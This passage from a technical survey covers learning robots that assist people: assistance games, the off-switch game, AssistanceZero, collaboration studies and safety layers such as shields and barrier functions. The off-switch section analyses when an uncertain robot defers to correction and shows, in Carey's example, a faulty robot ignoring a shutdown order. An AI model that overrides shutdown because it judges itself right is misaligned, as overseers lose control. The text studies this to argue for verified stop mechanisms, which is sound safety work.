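$\mathcal{S}$ and $\gamma$ mean the same as in a Markov decision process. $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the actions open to the human and the robot, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state after both have acted. $\Theta$ is the set of possible goals, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward if the goal is $\theta$. At the start, a state and a goal come from the distribution $P_0$. The human sees both, and the robot sees only the state. The best pair of policies maximizes

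$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The robot can learn about $\theta$ only from what the human does. After each human action, it updates its *belief*, which is the probability it assigns to each goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal pair of policies exists that depends only on the current state and this belief. Helping the person then becomes a partially observable problem in which their goal is the hidden part of the state.

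A robot can sometimes help most by waiting. For example, a dinner guest holds out her hand, and a robot can pass her the salt or the water. The right item earns 1 point, and the wrong one loses 2 because she has to give it back. Asking loses 0.2 points for the interruption, but the robot then passes the right item, for a total of 0.8. If the robot believes with probability $p$ that she wants the salt, the expected score for passing it immediately is $p - 2(1-p)$, or $3p - 2$.

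| Belief that she wants the salt | Pass the salt now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 94% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.80 |

At 80 percent the robot is probably right, and it should still ask. Only above about 93 percent is it better to act.

If she is deep in conversation, the robot can watch her hand instead. Suppose that each second of delay subtracts 0.1 points, and that each second her hand has an 80 percent chance of moving towards the item she wants. One movement towards the salt raises the robot's belief that she wants it from 50 to 80 percent, and a second raises it to 94. A robot that acts after a single movement scores 0.30 on average. One that waits until her hand has moved towards one item two more times than towards the other scores 0.53 and takes about three seconds. Waiting for a lead of three takes nearly five seconds and scores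 0.47. The best rule is to act at 94 percent, and it follows from the shared reward without any separate instruction to be patient.

The human also has a reason to make her goal easier for the robot to guess. In an example from the 2016 paper, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 points to her and a staple 0.48. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips. But a robot that initially considered all preferences equally likely would infer from this that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 points. If she instead makes one of each, she loses 0.04 points on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 points.

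This works only if the robot interprets her choice as she intended. The optimal pair of policies is the best two players could do if they had agreed on them beforehand, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a real robot would still have to deal with coordination problems. The robot in an assistance game can therefore have the same trouble as the Hanabi agents with their private codes.

### Why an uncertain robot defers, and when it stops

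Uncertainty about the goal also seems to give a robot a reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, considered a robot with three options. It can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait, in which case the person can either let it continue or switch it off. Switching off is worth 0, and the plan is worth $U$ to the person, which the robot can only estimate. If $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead, the robot's incentive to wait is

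$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^H(U)\,U\right] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U], 0\}$$

If the person never makes mistakes, they allow the plan exactly when it is worth carrying out. Then $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the outcome could be either good or bad.

People do make mistakes, and a simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose that the plan is worth +1 with probability $p$, which is at least one half, and −1 otherwise. The person judges it correctly with probability $r$. Acting at once is worth $2p - 1$ and waiting is worth $p + r - 1$, so

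$$\Delta = r - p$$

The robot defers to a person only if the person's judgement is more reliable than its own estimate. A robot that is 60 percent sure of its plan defers to anybody who is right more often than that, but one that is 99 percent sure defers to almost nobody. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when people reason imperfectly, a robot leaves its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out, however, that a very uncertain robot would defer readily but be too inefficient to be useful.

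Sometimes a robot should not defer to people. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off-switch. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, proved more generally that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers their preferences can do better than one that always obeys. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best.

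The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct. Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose that a robot clearing a table has no concept of stained carpets. If someone shouts "stop" because wine is dripping from a glass, no goal in the robot's model explains the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, which is the safer error. The researchers also suggest testing for missing features by checking whether the robot follows its first order. With one common way of estimating preferences, it nearly always should, so a refusal suggests that the model is missing something.

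Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can remove a robot's incentive to obey. In his game, a risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the person, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. With a probability of 10 percent, the robot's reward function has the wrong sign and values the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$, which is 2 or 54. Both numbers are higher than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action even if the person orders it to shut down. By its faulty values, shutting down is never the best choice, so it treats the order as a random mistake. The person loses 50 points in 5 percent of games, which lowers the average by 2.5, more than the best possible score in a single game.

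Programming the robot to obey the shutdown order unconditionally raises the average to 0.9 in the same game. This protection also fails if the faulty robot can avoid situations where the button works. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on one small, verified component being correct, rather than on the whole model of human values.

Carey's objection limits the argument for uncertainty but doesn't refute it. A robot that is unsure whether a person wants salt or water has a good reason to ask. But people most need to stop a robot when its model is wrong in a way its designers didn't foresee, and then the robot may be confident when it shouldn't be. Uncertainty about goals is worth building in, but it can't replace a stop button. All these results come from small mathematical games, not from experiments with robots.

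### AlphaZero's search with a hidden goal

For years, researchers solved assistance games with only a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. In a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each position holds one of ten block types, including air. Placing a correct block or removing a wrong one earns both players 1 point, and a mistake loses them 1. The plans came from houses that people had built for an earlier project, and the tests used houses not in the training set.

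Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. It easily learned to build a house from a plan it could see, but gave no help when the plan was hidden. They suspect that the reward was too noisy because it depended on the person's actions as well as the assistant's. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were also wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers warn that such a reward could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from working.

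AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. Its network takes the game history, $h$, as input. Like AlphaZero's network, it outputs a policy and a value, but it also predicts which block type belongs at each position in the finished house and what the person will do next.

The search needs both predictions. AlphaZero could look ahead because the rules told it what each move led to and who had won, but here the next state depends on the person and the reward depends on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero selects the assistant's action with nearly the same formula as AlphaZero, then draws a human action at random from the network's prediction. It computes the resulting grid exactly and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals:

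$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} \hat p(\theta \mid h')\, R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

Here $h'$ is the history with the two new actions added. Suppose the network gives a 60 percent probability to a stone block at some position. Placing one there is worth 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2 points, on average. If the probability is 40 percent, placing it is worth −0.2 points, so the assistant does better to work elsewhere or wait. The network also updates its guess about the house after each imagined human action, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn by waiting.

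The policy and value outputs learn much as they do in AlphaZero, while the two new outputs learn from the true plan and the person's actual moves. The network tended to overfit to the houses it had trained on most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for changing its earlier predictions about the goal too much.

The table shows the results over 1,000 test houses with a simulated person.

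| Assistant | House completed | Simulated person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The last row is the most useful for robotics. This assistant needed search only during training, whereas AlphaGo Zero played far worse without search. A robot with no time to look ahead could in principle run the trained network alone.

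### Choosing a simulated person

An assistant trained with an unrealistic partner may not help real people, as the *Overcooked* experiments showed. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them with an expert human assistant, and compared eight simulated builders. Builders trained by reinforcement learning to work as efficiently as possible finished about 96 percent of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42 percent. The best imitation model predicted people's individual actions well but finished only 17 percent, probably because its small errors accumulated. A tree search guided by the imitation model, which combined the two approaches, finished 44 percent. Assistants trained with the over-efficient builders performed worst, and the researchers trained their final assistant with the combined model.

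They compared AssistanceZero with two other assistants, modelled on how developers train language-model assistants. The first had learned to predict a builder's next action and carried it out when it was confident, much like a code-completion program. The second had also learned to imitate the expert human assistant. The simulated person needed 245 actions to build alone, about 240 with either of these assistants and 179 with AssistanceZero. They did not fully compare AssistanceZero with training from human preferences, the method of Christiano and colleagues, because people would have struggled to judge single steps such as moving left.

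Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with the imitation assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with the human expert, in a balanced order and without knowing which assistant they had. They rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

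With AssistanceZero, people needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They were also impressed by how it responded to corrections. If the assistant built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. The assistant treats a correction as evidence of what the person wants and uses it within seconds, without changing its weights, whereas RECAP, the espresso robot's training method, uses corrections as examples for the next round of training.

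Minecraft has most of the conditions that helped AlphaZero. The rules are exact, practice requires only computing time, and a player can undo a wrong block with one action. The experiment therefore shows that search can work with an unknown goal when little else is difficult. Training also required a large collection of complete plans, each with an exact score, and nobody has such a collection for how families like their tables cleared.

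### Looking for a lost object together

Robots in the physical world have much simpler versions of this ability. In *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Mehri Shervedani, Li and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed Baxter robot helped people look for an object hidden in a drawer, a cabinet or a shelf. The person chose a coloured cup or ball without knowing where it was. The person and the robot then talked and pointed as they searched, and the robot opened drawers and showed what it found.

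Reinforcement learning trained only the part of the robot that decides what to say and do next, while other methods handled speech recognition, gesture recognition and movement. The trained part tracks the type of object, the likely location and the object itself, and records whether each is unknown, matches what the person has in mind or differs from it. The robot learned a Q-function by practising with a simulated user built from recordings of nursing students helping older people. It first learned by imitation, and without this start it did worse even after 10,000 practice conversations. The reward function took away 1 point per action, gave 2 for success and took away 50 for an impossible step, such as checking a location before the person had named one.

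Twelve healthy adults completed 75 trials, of which 96 percent succeeded, after an average of 6.3 turns. The robot responded unsuitably to 46 of 469 human inputs. Only about seven of these errors came from the learned policy, and most of the others came from errors in recognizing speech or gestures.

The comparison with the researchers' earlier system, which used hand-written rules, is weak. That system succeeded in 85.7 percent of trials with seven other people, but its speech recognition made serious errors 17.3 percent of the time, compared with 6.4 percent for the new one. When the input was correct, the learned policy chose a suitable action 97.8 percent of the time and the hand-written rules did so 96.9 percent of the time. The higher success rate may therefore have little to do with reinforcement learning. The study does show that a learned policy can match the hand-written rules,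 but learning doesn't remove all the manual work, since each new task needs its own simulated user.

### False starts

In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm to help people assemble things without being told what to do next. In one task, a person attached the seat and back of a miniature chair, and the robot had to see which part the person was working on and offer the matching bolts and screwdriver. The researchers trained the vision-language-action model π0.5 on 100 demonstrations per task, using imitation learning and no reinforcement learning.

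The robot sometimes offered a tool before the person was ready because the model plans its movements in blocks of 16 steps, or 1.6 seconds at the speed of the demonstrations. In a demonstration where the robot holds a screwdriver and waits, one block might begin half a second before the person reaches for it. The camera image at the start of that block shows the person still busy, but the later movements already go towards the person's hand. From such examples, the model learns that it can start moving towards the hand while the person is still working.

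To measure this, Xu and colleagues left the robot holding an object in front of a motionless person for five minutes. When the robot carried out all 16 steps before looking again, it handed over the object too early 2.8 times on average. Looking again after every four steps reduced this to 0.1 but made the movements jerkier. Their solution keeps the 16-step blocks but generates 16 candidate movements, favours those that stay near the positions where the robot waited in the demonstrations, and pulls the arm gently towards the nearest of these positions. With this correction, the robot made no early handovers in eight trials.

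In the example of the salt and the water, the robot can calculate when waiting is worth more than acting. A policy that copies demonstrations does not calculate this and waits only because the demonstrator did. The correction manually adds a preference for waiting. In a separate test with 12-step blocks, it slowed the robot's average reaction to an outstretched hand from 0.29 to 0.40 seconds.

### Faster work and more bumps

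Sixteen people then assembled a model radio with two versions of this robot. One looked again after every four steps, and the other used 12-step blocks with the correction. Everyone finished the task with both. The second version was significantly faster and needed fewer resets by the experimenters, though it made more small mistakes that it corrected itself. Eleven people preferred it, but it bumped people's hands eight times during handovers, compared with once for the first version. Most of the bumps were light, and nobody was injured.

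The faster version, which people preferred, therefore also made more physical contact with them. Questionnaires on workload, usability and trust in the robot showed no significant difference between the versions, and nobody mentioned the bumps as a source of discomfort in the interviews. In the object search, people rated their comfort at 5.7 out of 7, but that study did not compare comfort between systems. Neither study gives a reason to assume that a faster or preferred robot touches people less.

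The lack of a difference in the questionnaires is weak evidence that people felt equally safe. When 16 people try both versions, a difference must be fairly large, about three quarters of a standard deviation, for a standard test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The difference in bumps is also uncertain, because it only just reached significance and the researchers ran many comparisons without correcting for how many they ran.

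Short sessions also make it hard to separate the robot's ability from people's adjustment to it. In the object search, the share of suitable responses rose from 86.6 percent in each person's first three trials to 95.1 percent in the later ones. The researchers suggest that people may have changed how they interacted with the robot. Sessions of less than an hour can't show whether people would adapt further or grow careless around the arm after weeks of use. Mehri Shervedani and colleagues intend their system for older people and people with disabilities, but tested it only on healthy adults.

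The two experiments with physical robots are a much weaker test of reinforcement learning than the Minecraft study. In one, the robot used it to choose among a small set of utterances and gestures, and the other didn't use it at all. Neither included physical collaboration such as carrying a table, where a robot can't stop moving while it works out what the person wants.

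## Limits on what a learning robot may do

Most of the bumps in the radio experiment were light, but a heavier or faster arm that made the same mistake could break somebody's wrist. The sixth premise, that failure harms nobody, is therefore false for any robot that works within reach of people. Resetting the trial is enough after a lost game or a dropped cup, but it doesn't undo an injury.

A robot can be dangerous while it learns or after it has learned. Ace learned its strokes in a simulator, where hitting the table with the racket did no damage, but the finished policy controlled a physical racket in play against people. When a physical robot learns from scratch, the danger starts with the first trial, because its first movements are random. Kiemel and Kröger (2021) point out in *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* that a humanoid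 moving at random is likely to knock its own arms together. A penalty for collisions doesn't help at that stage, since the robot has to collide before it can learn from the penalty. Simulators and demonstrations remove much of the danger during learning, but they can't guarantee that the finished policy is safe, because it will encounter situations that the training left out.

### Putting a price on harm

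A designer could subtract points from the reward for every collision, but would have to guess how many. A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the harm separate from the reward. It adds a cost $c$ to the usual list of states, actions, probabilities and rewards, and sets a limit $d$ on the expected total cost. *SafeDojo* (2026), a project that trains vision-language-action models to avoid obstacles, uses this form:

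$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

The cost $c_t$ might be 1 when the arm touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. A designer can also set several costs, each with its own limit. But a designer who leaves broken glass out of the reward can just as easily leave it out of the costs.

The usual way to train under such a limit is the *Lagrangian method*, which puts a price $\eta$ on the cost and adjusts the price during training. If $J^r$ and $J^c$ stand for the expected reward and cost, the policy maximizes

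$$J^r(\pi) - \eta\left(J^c(\pi) - d\right)$$

The training program raises $\eta$ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit, but never to less than zero.

Suppose a robot may touch somebody in at most 10 percent of trials. If it clears a table quickly, it earns a reward of 10 points but touches somebody in 30 percent of trials. If it works slowly, it earns 8 points and touches somebody in 5 percent. With no penalty for contact, the robot learns to work quickly and exceeds the limit, so the algorithm raises the penalty. Once the penalty is above 8 points for each trial with contact, working slowly is the better choice. The contact rate then drops below the limit, and the algorithm lowers the penalty again. A designer using a fixed penalty would have had to guess whether to set it above or below 8.

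The best policy in this example is to work quickly in one trial out of five, which brings the average to exactly the 10 percent limit. The learner goes all the way to the limit because behavior that leads to more contact with people also earns more reward.

In practice the price may not have time to settle. *SafeDojo* updates it by

$$\eta \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \eta + 0.05\,(\bar c - 0.2)\right)$$

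where $\bar c$ is the average cost of 16 attempts. An average cost of 0.6 raises the price by only 0.02, and training consists of 20 to 100 updates, so the starting price matters a good deal. On one simulated task, the robot succeeded without a collision in 58 percent of trials when the price started at 0.2, in 38 percent when it started at 0.1, and in 26 percent when it started at 0.6. The designer is still guessing a number, although a less critical one than a fixed penalty.

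### What an average leaves out

Suppose a robot gets 1 penalty point for brushing someone's sleeve and 1,000 for breaking a wrist, and may average at most 1 point per trial. A robot that brushes a sleeve in every trial meets this limit, and so does one that breaks a wrist once every 1,000 trials and otherwise touches nobody. At 20 trials a day, the second robot would break a wrist about every 50 days. Lowering the limit to 0.1 points would lengthen this interval to about 500 days.

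The Lagrangian method can also underestimate the risk of such an accident because it is rare. In 100 practice trials, the second robot has a 90 percent chance of hurting nobody. In that case, the training program would measure zero harm and lower the penalty for it.

Discounting also understates harm that occurs later in a task. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts for only 5 percent as much as one at the start, even if it injures a person just as badly. A designer can leave harm undiscounted, but the limit still applies to an average.

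*SafeDojo* uses a different summary, the average predicted risk over the 16 riskiest steps of an attempt. Short dangerous moments therefore count for more than they would in an average over the whole attempt. The final policy scored 0.101 against a limit of 0.2, but according to the paper, this doesn't establish that the robot meets the original limit once deployed. The underlying labels record only whether the arm touched an obstacle, so a light touch and a hard blow count the same.

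### Checking single actions

A *safety layer* checks or corrects the policy's actions before they reach the motors. It can enforce a rule at every step, whereas a standard constrained Markov decision process only limits a total across steps.

*Shielding* is one way to build such a layer. The designer writes a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for rules with conditions such as "never" and "not until". A program combines the rule with a simplified model of the surroundings to work out in advance which actions could lead to a violation, and the shield blocks those actions. The shield must act while a violation can still be avoided. If a wheeled robot at full speed needs two metres to stop, the shield has to intervene before the robot comes within two metres of a staircase, even though it has not yet broken any rule.

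The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) depends only on what goes into and out of the learner, so a simple shield can guard a complicated network. In the experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned better. The main drawback is that somebody has to supply a model of which actions are unsafe.

A *control barrier function* suits continuous movement better than a list of forbidden actions. It is a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For an arm near a milk carton, $h$ can be the distance between them. The layer then changes the policy's command $u_{\text{policy}}$ as little as possible:

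$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The condition sets a speed limit that shrinks with the distance, so the gripper can keep getting closer to the carton without ever reaching it. With $\alpha = 10$ per second, the gripper may approach at 1 metre per second from 10 centimetres away, but only at 0.2 metres per second from 2 centimetres. If the policy commands 0.5 metres per second towards the carton and 0.3 sideways at 2 centimetres, the layer cuts the approach speed to 0.2 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

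*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this formula, with $\alpha = 10$, in AEGIS, a layer that can be added to existing vision-language-action models. A vision-language model identifies the single most important obstacle from the instruction and the scene. Other software locates that obstacle with depth cameras and fits an ellipsoid around it, and $h$ is the distance between this ellipsoid and a second one around the gripper. The correction itself takes about a third of a millisecond.

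Barrier functions can also protect the robot from its own policy's commands. The filter in *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) corrects the joint accelerations that a policy trained by reinforcement learning would produce. On an arm with seven joints and a humanoid with 19, it substantially reduced constraint violations with no measurable loss in normal performance. Under aggressive commands, the filtered robots also kept operating longer than robots with only a cap on motor torque.

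### A stopping motion checked in advance

Correcting an action fails if no safe action is left. Kiemel and Kröger avoid this by letting the robot start a movement only if their program has already found a safe way to stop it. At each decision, the program computes the short movement that the network chooses, adds a braking motion that brings the robot to a complete stop, and runs both in a physics simulator. If nothing collides and no motor exceeds its torque limit, the robot carries out the short movement. Otherwise it carries out the braking motion from the previous decision, which the simulator has already checked.

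The safety argument starts from a robot at rest, which is safe. The robot starts moving only when it has a checked way to stop, and it replaces that stopping motion only with another checked one. It can therefore always fall back on a checked stopping motion, however bad the network's suggestions are. This holds from the first random movement of training, when constrained reinforcement learning offers the least protection. The method worked in simulation with up to four arms and more than 30 joints, and on one real industrial arm.

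Checking that a robot can stop guarantees safety only if the robot is safe when stationary, which a two-legged robot in mid-step is not. In the simulated car tests in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a stopped car is safe, so checking that the car can stop gives a filter with a proof. A learned value function that estimates which states are safe only approximates such a filter.

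Ace uses Kiemel and Kröger's method at table tennis speed. Dürr and colleagues report that its policy sets a target position and speed for each joint every 32 milliseconds. One program computes a smooth path to that target, called a segment. Another computes a "reset trajectory", which takes the arm from the end of the segment to a resting position. The robot's interface then checks whether the segment and the reset together would make the arm hit itself or the table. If not, the segment runs. Otherwise, the arm follows the reset trajectory from the previous segment instead of trying to hit the ball. Ace's training uses the same check and ends a practice shot when a collision is predicted, so the policy also learns to avoid movements that the check would reject.

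Dürr and colleagues call the earlier reset trajectory "guaranteed to be safe". The guarantee assumes that the model represents the shapes of the arm and table correctly, that the table hasn't moved, and that the motors follow the computed path. Sony AI's engineers had reason to trust the last assumption, because the arm lagged behind its commanded position by less than 5 milliseconds even at full speed. The check doesn't cover the player. Kiemel and Kröger note that nobody can guarantee that a robot will avoid obstacles that move arbitrarily, and recommend keeping it out of areas with such obstacles.

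The organizers kept the player away from Ace by other means. They told players not to enter the robot's side of the court, and a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything crossing it, would have triggered an emergency stop if anyone had entered. Nobody set it off, so the matches tested the collision check only against the arm itself and the table. The players also wore goggles.

### How far away a person has to be

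If the person can come closer, the robot needs enough room to stop. Suppose that it moves at speed $v_R$ towards a person who approaches at speed $v_H$. It reacts after a time $t_r$ and then brakes with deceleration $a$. The least safe distance is

$$S = v_H\left(t_r + \frac{v_R}{a}\right) + v_R\, t_r + \frac{v_R^2}{2a}$$

The first term is how far the person walks before the robot has stopped. The others are how far the robot moves while reacting and while braking. If the robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the total is 0.96 + 0.10 + 0.25, or about 1.3 metres. Any error in locating the person must be added to this. The table shows how the distance changes when one number changes.

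| Change | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.31 m |
| Reaction time of 0.02 s, as fast as Ace | 1.10 m |
| Braking twice as hard | 0.79 m |
| Robot at half the speed | 0.67 m |

Fast reactions, Ace's great advantage at table tennis, shorten the distance a robot must keep from a person by only about 20 centimetres, because most of that distance is what the person walks while the robot brakes. Halving the robot's speed shortens it by three times as much.

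With these numbers, a robot half a metre from an approaching person may move at only about 0.34 metres per second, and it must have stopped by 16 centimetres, so it could never hand anybody a cup. Robots that touch people as part of their work therefore need limits on contact force as well as on distance.

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a shield based on the same idea. It computes everywhere the person and the arm could reach, and makes sure the arm has stopped completely before the person is within its range. The person could still walk into the stationary arm. The shield also improved learning, because collisions no longer cut practice episodes short. They tested it in simulation with recorded human movements, so the simulated people couldn't react to the robot.

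### Collisions and task success in recent experiments

A collision rate means little without a success rate, because a robot can avoid all collisions by never moving. In their own simulated tests, Hu, Liu and colleagues added AEGIS to the π0.5 model and raised the share of collision-free trials from 17 to 69 percent. Task success also rose, from 58 to 68 percent, because without AEGIS, the robot often knocked over the obstacle, which then blocked its way or hid the object it was looking for.

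In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model under explicit limits on unsafe behaviour. They first designed situations that provoked such behaviour, then used constrained reinforcement learning to suppress it. They report an 83.58 percent improvement in safety over the best earlier method, with slightly better task performance. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, contrasts this approach, which handles the task and the limits in a single training objective, with penalties added afterwards and filters at deployment.

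*SafeDojo* compared all three approaches from the same starting model, which was trained to imitate collision-free demonstrations. Its own method practises in a learned video model of the world. One network estimates from the generated images whether the task is succeeding, and another predicts the probability of touching the obstacle at each step. All the collisions the method learned from happened in simulation. The table shows averages over 16 simulated tasks with an obstacle near the target. The collision rates are calculated from the individual task results.

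| Method | Trials with a collision | Task success | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 36.1% | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| With AEGIS | 18.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% |
| SafeVLA | 28.8% | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| SafeDojo | 27.3% | 64.5% | 53.3% |

AEGIS prevented the most collisions but lowered task success by 20 percentage points, the reverse of its developers' result. In one task, placing a mug and a pudding, it avoided every collision but never finished. The starting models may explain part of the difference. The imitation model already avoided collisions in 64 percent of trials, so the filter had fewer collisions to prevent. The filter can also push the arm into positions that were not in the model's training data. Hu, Liu and colleagues themselves observed that after avoiding an obstacle, the arm was sometimes unusually high above the table, and the policy then behaved erratically.

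SafeVLA reduced collisions here by about a fifth, far less than the 83.58 percent its developers reported. They used different tasks and a different measure of safety, so the figures don't contradict each other, but a percentage from one benchmark is clearly a poor guide to results on another. SafeDojo's lead also nearly disappeared when the researchers moved the obstacles to places not used in training. It then succeeded without a collision in 49.6 percent of trials, and SafeVLA in 49.5 percent.

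Each method then had ten trials on each of five tasks, using real robot arms with a box in the way. WoVR also practises in a learned world model, but has no safety limit.

| Method | Task success | Success without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20% | 10% |
| With AEGIS | 18% | 16% |
| SafeVLA | 40% | 36% |
| WoVR | 66% | 22% |
| SafeDojo | 76% | 70% |

WoVR succeeded in 33 trials but touched the box in 22 of them, while SafeDojo succeeded in 38 and touched it in three. These figures come from SafeDojo's developers and leave out any contacts in failed trials. Even so, the gap in safe successes, 35 against 11, is too large to be due to chance. Together with the simulated results, it suggests that training a policy to avoid collisions need not make it worse at the task, whereas using an outside system to correct a policy without that training often does.

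A 30 percent rate of failure or contact would still be far too high if the box were a person's arm. The obstacles in these experiments were also stationary.

### The case against safety layers, and the replies

A safety layer can only protect what it perceives and models correctly. Hu, Liu and colleagues proved that with AEGIS the gripper will not collide with the obstacle, provided that the system identifies the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids representing the gripper and the obstacle fully enclose them. Yet 31 percent of trials in the full version of their test included a collision. The researchers mainly blame perception errors, which meant that the proof's conditions were not always met. Sometimes the vision-language model named the wrong object, or the software misplaced it or cut off part of its shape. The rest of the arm, which the proof doesn't cover, also hit things.

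Learned filters have the same problem. The one in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) takes its rule in words, such as which object to avoid. When the researchers deliberately steered the arm towards the forbidden object, the arm still touched it in 26 percent of runs on one task and 38 percent on another. A person could not rely on the filter to keep a hand safe. It also blocked harmless contact, keeping the arm from touching a permitted object in 26 and 44 percent of runs.

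Most shields assume known dynamics, but designers seldom know them. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build this uncertainty into the model. Their shield works with a set of possible transition probabilities and requires the chance of staying safe to be high enough even in the worst case. They prove that it allows every policy that is safe in this sense and no others, and they show how to estimate the set from samples. This deals well with a floor that may be more or less slippery than expected, but it doesn't help with a child whom the model leaves out altogether.

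Learned safety filters can handle harms that nobody can express as a distance, such as spills. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets. Without a filter, it always spilled them. All the filters prevented spills, though some did so by not lifting the bag. The best one lifted it safely in 80 percent of trials.

Defenders can also argue that the layer need not be perfect, because it only has to catch the policy's mistakes. If a policy moves towards somebody's hand once in 100 trials, the layer misses one hand in ten, and the two fail independently, the arm hits a hand once in 1,000 trials. But if both use the same camera and the fruit bowl hides the hand, the rate could stay at one in 100. A separate sensor therefore helps more than a second network processing the same image. Designers could also make the robot treat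 every hidden area as if it contained a hand and slow down there.

The most convincing reply is to choose limits that need little perception. A motor's torque limit needs none, Ace's collision check needs only a fixed table, and its light curtain doesn't have to recognize what crosses the beam. These protections are most reliable where people stay out. At a dinner table, hands and glasses are always within the robot's reach, so a light curtain would stop the robot before it picked up the first plate. The safety layer would have to tell a hand from a napkin, so it would again depend on cameras and learned models.

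## Average success and rare failures

A safety layer that relies on cameras will sometimes fail to detect a person's hand, and safety then depends on the policy itself. A robot that outperforms people at a job is not necessarily safe around them, because a high win rate still leaves plenty of room for accidents. Swift won most of its races against champion drone pilots, but most of its losses followed a collision.

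"It outperforms people" is usually a claim about *average-case performance*, the expected result over the situations that a policy normally meets. Safety depends much more on *worst-case performance*, the result in the least favourable situation it could meet. If $J(\pi, x)$ is the expected result of policy $\pi$ in situation $x$, the two quantities are

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[J(\pi, x)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{x \in X} J(\pi, x)$$

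where $D$ is the distribution of situations and $X$ is the set of all situations that can occur. A situation that comes up once in a million trials barely changes the average, but it may be the worst case. The average also goes out of date under *distribution shift*, which means that the policy meets a different mix of situations in use than in training or testing. A robot that learned in one kitchen and works in another is an example.

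### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

If good average play ever leads to good worst-case play, it should in Go, because the best programs are far stronger than people, an opponent can only place stones or pass, and in self-play the program always faces an opponent that is trying to win. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

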